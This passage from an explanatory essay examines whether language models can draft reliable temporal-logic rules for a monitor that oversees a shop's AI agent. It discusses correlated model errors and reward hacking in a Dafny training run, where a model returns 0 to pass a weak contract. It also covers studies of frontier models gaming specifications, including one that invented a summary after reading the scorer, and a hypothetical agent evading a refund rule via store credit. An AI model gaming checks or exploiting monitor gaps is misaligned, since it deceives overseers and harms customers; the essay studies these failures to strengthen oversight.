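The risk depends on how much the drafter's oversights overlap with the agent's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the drafter overlooks 10% of the hazardous actions possible in the shop, and that the agent would take 10% of all such actions if nothing stopped it. If the oversights and mistakes are independent, the monitor stops nine in ten of the agent's violations, and the agent takes 1% of the hazardous actions because no rule covers them. If they are identical, the monitor stops none of the violations, and the agent takes the full 10%.

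Even very different models are likely to share some failures, because some hazards are harder to foresee and avoid than others. Suppose neither model fails on the easier half of the hazards, and each independently fails on 20% of the rest. Each model then fails on 10% of all hazards, but they fail together on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all hazards. A human drafter who found the same hazards difficult would leave the same gaps.

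### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models from one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

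Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A value of 0 means the two models agree only as often as independent models would. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. If the shop has one model review another's draft, a similar reviewer may therefore be too lenient.

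These experiments used general knowledge questions, not specifications. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that agreement on a wrong answer must be compared with how likely models in general are to give that answer. The shop's risk also depends on a different quantity, how often the drafter and the agent fail on the same hazard.

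Experiments on code give more direct evidence because they count how often programs fail on the same test. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program, but had coding agents write 48 versions. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million random tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification. The human programmers' versions had also failed together more often than expected, so the problem is not limited to language models.

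*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies non-temporal specifications, which relate a program's inputs to its outputs. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Among 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash, the most common wrong version appeared eight times and the correct one five times, so a vote among the drafts would select the wrong one. That version always allows the answer −1, so it accepts a program that overlooks a decrease at the start of the list.

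Dai and colleagues have the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative. A model's repeated drafts evidently share errors, some of which disappear when the model has to express the requirement differently.

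No published experiment appears to test the third premise directly. To test it, two models could each draft rules for the shop and each act as the shop's agent without a monitor. People would label the violations, and the experimenters would count how many each set of rules missed. The results would directly support the premise if each model's rules missed more of its own violations than of the other model's, after allowing for differences in overall quality.

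### Training that finds weak specifications

An agent trained with a reward for passing the check can also find gaps without sharing the drafter's blind spots. Tan (2026) documents this with Dafny contracts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs for contracts that came with the tasks. The model received the highest reward when Dafny verified the program and partial credit when the program only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

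Tan then inspected the outputs for five held-out tasks. In one, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In another, the contract required the result to equal *RemainingFarmArea(a, b)* and included the code for that function, which the model's program just called.

The program that returns 0 is wrong, while the one that calls the supplied function returns the right answer. The second shortcut wouldn't harm a user, but it undermines the training because the model learns nothing about solving the problem.

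Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from such shortcuts. Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, keeping the 1,149 whose contracts matched the task and did not give away too much of the solution. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 does not measure the earlier exploitation either, because the new tasks came from more sources, excluded trivial problems and used a different output format.

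The shop would create a similar incentive if it trained its agent to satisfy customers and penalised it for each alarm from the monitor. Suppose the agent can issue store credit, which the refund rule does not mention. The agent could then earn the full reward by giving store credit to unverified customers.

### Specification gaming by finished models

Models can exploit weak criteria after training too. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define specification gaming as taking an action that scores highly but that the developers or users did not intend. They built eight settings where a model could do this. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the agent must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of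 the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then invented a summary.

Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models may behave differently. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a likely cause of the behaviour. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version trained with it gamed specifications 32% to 170% more often than the version without it, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others. Instructions not to exploit particular features of the setting reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

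None of the eight settings had a monitor with temporal rules. A monitor that blocks an action gives the agent no score to maximise, although the agent may still look for another way to finish its task. The claim that agents find gaps in drafted temporal rules this way is still an extrapolation.

### Misleading text in documents and logs

A drafter reads some text written by outsiders, such as customers' messages in the shop's logs and tool descriptions that may come from other companies. If misleading text leads an agent to make one improper refund, the damage may end with that session, but if it leads a drafter to add an exception to the refund rule, the exception applies to every later session until somebody notices. This argument relies on an analogy with prompt injection, and none of the drafting experiments described so far tested it.

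A description can also mislead by leaving something out. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) treat tool descriptions as untrusted evidence. They tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions and outward functions. A drafter that saw only the descriptions would have no reason to write different rules for the two groups. With added evidence from running the tools, Ravindran and Deochake's handwritten rules classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly.

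The shop can limit the danger by drafting from documents it controls and reducing its logs to event names and simple values before the model reads them. It can also require a source sentence for each rule and have a person check every exception, since someone seeking an improper refund would want an exception.

### Reviewers who cannot read the formula

Human review helps only if the reviewer understands what the formula permits. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The participants judged whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task, and they were right 45% of the time on average.

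Participants also tended to approve the rules they were shown, so they judged valid rules more accurately than invalid ones. That bias is especially harmful in a review meant to catch bad drafts. Participants were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence. An expert's confident approval may therefore be weak evidence that a formula is correct.

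*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents misconceptions about LTL among both researchers and learners, based on three written surveys and a round of interviews in which people reasoned aloud. In the surveys, people translated LTL into English, translated English into LTL, and judged whether a trace satisfies a formula. Separating these tasks helps to show whether someone has misread the notation or misunderstood what the operators mean.

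Specifications written by people can also be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 handwritten program specifications in Lean, and found 80 that were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. An earlier check based on automatically generated tests had flagged only 18. Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive, for example because they left some behaviour unconstrained.

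The audit also counts in favour of language models, because agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 flagged the errors. The agents had to support each claim with an argument or a counterexample, which the benchmark's creators could judge more easily than a formula alone. The shop could ask for the same, since its manager can judge a trace without reading the formula, as in ARTEMIS.

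### Written rules and runtime judgement

The main argument for drafting rules is that it may be better than having a language model judge each action as the shop's agent takes it. The judge may make the same mistakes as the agent too, and its verdict can change with the wording of a conversation. A written rule gives the same verdict on the same events every time. People can inspect it, test it on old sessions and correct it before the agent runs.

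In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake implemented one policy as logical rules, as ordinary program code and as instructions to a language model, and gave all three the same facts about each tool and task. All three classified the 20 runtime scenarios correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that written rules are more accurate. Their advantages are that they are predictable and give a clear reason for each decision.

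A fixed rule also misses the same violations in every session. If an agent discovers that issuing store credit avoids the refund rule, the method will always work, whereas a runtime judge might notice it in some sessions. The shop can close the gap permanently once somebody finds it, so it should keep looking for violations in sessions that raise no alarm.

### Using different models

The shop could also choose a drafter and an agent from different developers, but much of the overlap in their errors would remain. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, with accuracy and other characteristics held constant.

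Other studies find a larger benefit from using a different model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from one model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. The paper found no clear difference between models of the same family and unrelated ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a majority vote among several programs improves reliability. Across twelve models and 224 problems, a vote among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%.

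Voting is also the wrong way to combine drafted rules if the main concern is omissions, because it discards a rule that only one drafter found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The shop should instead collect every rule that any drafter proposes and have a person review the list. This longer list will also contain more bad rules, including rules that copy faulty behaviour, like those Wang and colleagues found, and bans as broad as o1's rule against all pouring.

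### Checking a draft against human restrictions

If people have already written some restrictions in LTL, a program can check whether a draft complies with them. A draft φ complies with a restriction ψ if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. In other words, the language of φ (the set of all traces it accepts) is included in the language of ψ.

To check whether the draft complies with the restriction, a program converts both formulas into automata and searches for a trace that the draft's automaton accepts and the restriction's automaton rejects. If no such trace exists, the draft complies. Otherwise, the trace is a counterexample that a person or a language model can use to repair the draft.

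Here are the results for four possible drafts when the restriction is (¬refund) W verify:

| Draft | Complies? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (¬refund) U verify | Yes | Also rejects sessions with neither a refund nor a verification |
| G ¬refund | Yes | Bans all refunds |
| refund ∧ ¬refund | Yes | Rejects every session |
| G(refund → F verify) | No | Permits ⟨refund, verify⟩ |

The check detects drafts that permit too much, but not drafts that forbid too much. Even a contradiction passes, because it accepts no traces, including the forbidden ones.

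*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a tool that includes this check. GPT-4 translates driving instructions into LTL and revises the formula after each counterexample, for up to 25 rounds. Li and colleagues tested the tool on 50 generated instructions with a single restriction. They report that 98% of the initial formulas violated the restriction and none of the final ones did.

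The 0% follows from the design, because AutoSafeLTL returns only formulas that pass the check. It returned a formula for 36 of the 50 instructions. Some of the 14 failures came from crashes in the checking software, and in others no compliant formula existed.

The paper's worked example also shows how a repair can remove part of the task. The original instruction begins with driving straight for 200 metres. In the final formula, this step has become F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m, which every possible run satisfies because the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does.

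As printed, the final formula does not comply with the restriction. For example, it accepts a run in which the car never moves or turns, and the only true proposition is *destinationLeftOnMapleStreet* at the second step. The restriction requires that if a condition about turning always holds, the car must be driving straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination at every step. The condition holds in this run only because the car never turns or drives straight, so the restriction rejects the run. Li and colleagues may have checked different versions from the ones they printed, but the restriction is still a strange safety rule, and a guarantee of compliance with it is little evidence of safe driving.

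The check can also fail because of how propositions are named. AutoSafeLTL uses a language model to match the propositions in the draft to those in the restriction, but in the example *right_turn_Maple_St* remained separate from *right_turn*, so the automata treat them as unrelated events.

The shop's monitor can enforce the human-written restrictions alongside the draft and block whatever either one forbids, so the draft itself doesn't need to comply with them. The restrictions then protect the shop even if the draft is poor. But neither this arrangement nor an inclusion check covers a hazard the restrictions omit, such as unapproved large refunds.

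The shop could still use its restrictions to estimate how much a drafter misses. It would hide them from the model, have the model draft rules from the policy documents, and count how many of the restrictions the drafted rules together imply. If the rules imply 18 of 20 and are not so strict that they block ordinary sessions, the drafter has covered 90% of the listed hazards. It probably covers a smaller share of unlisted hazards, because those that people failed to list are likely to be harder to foresee.
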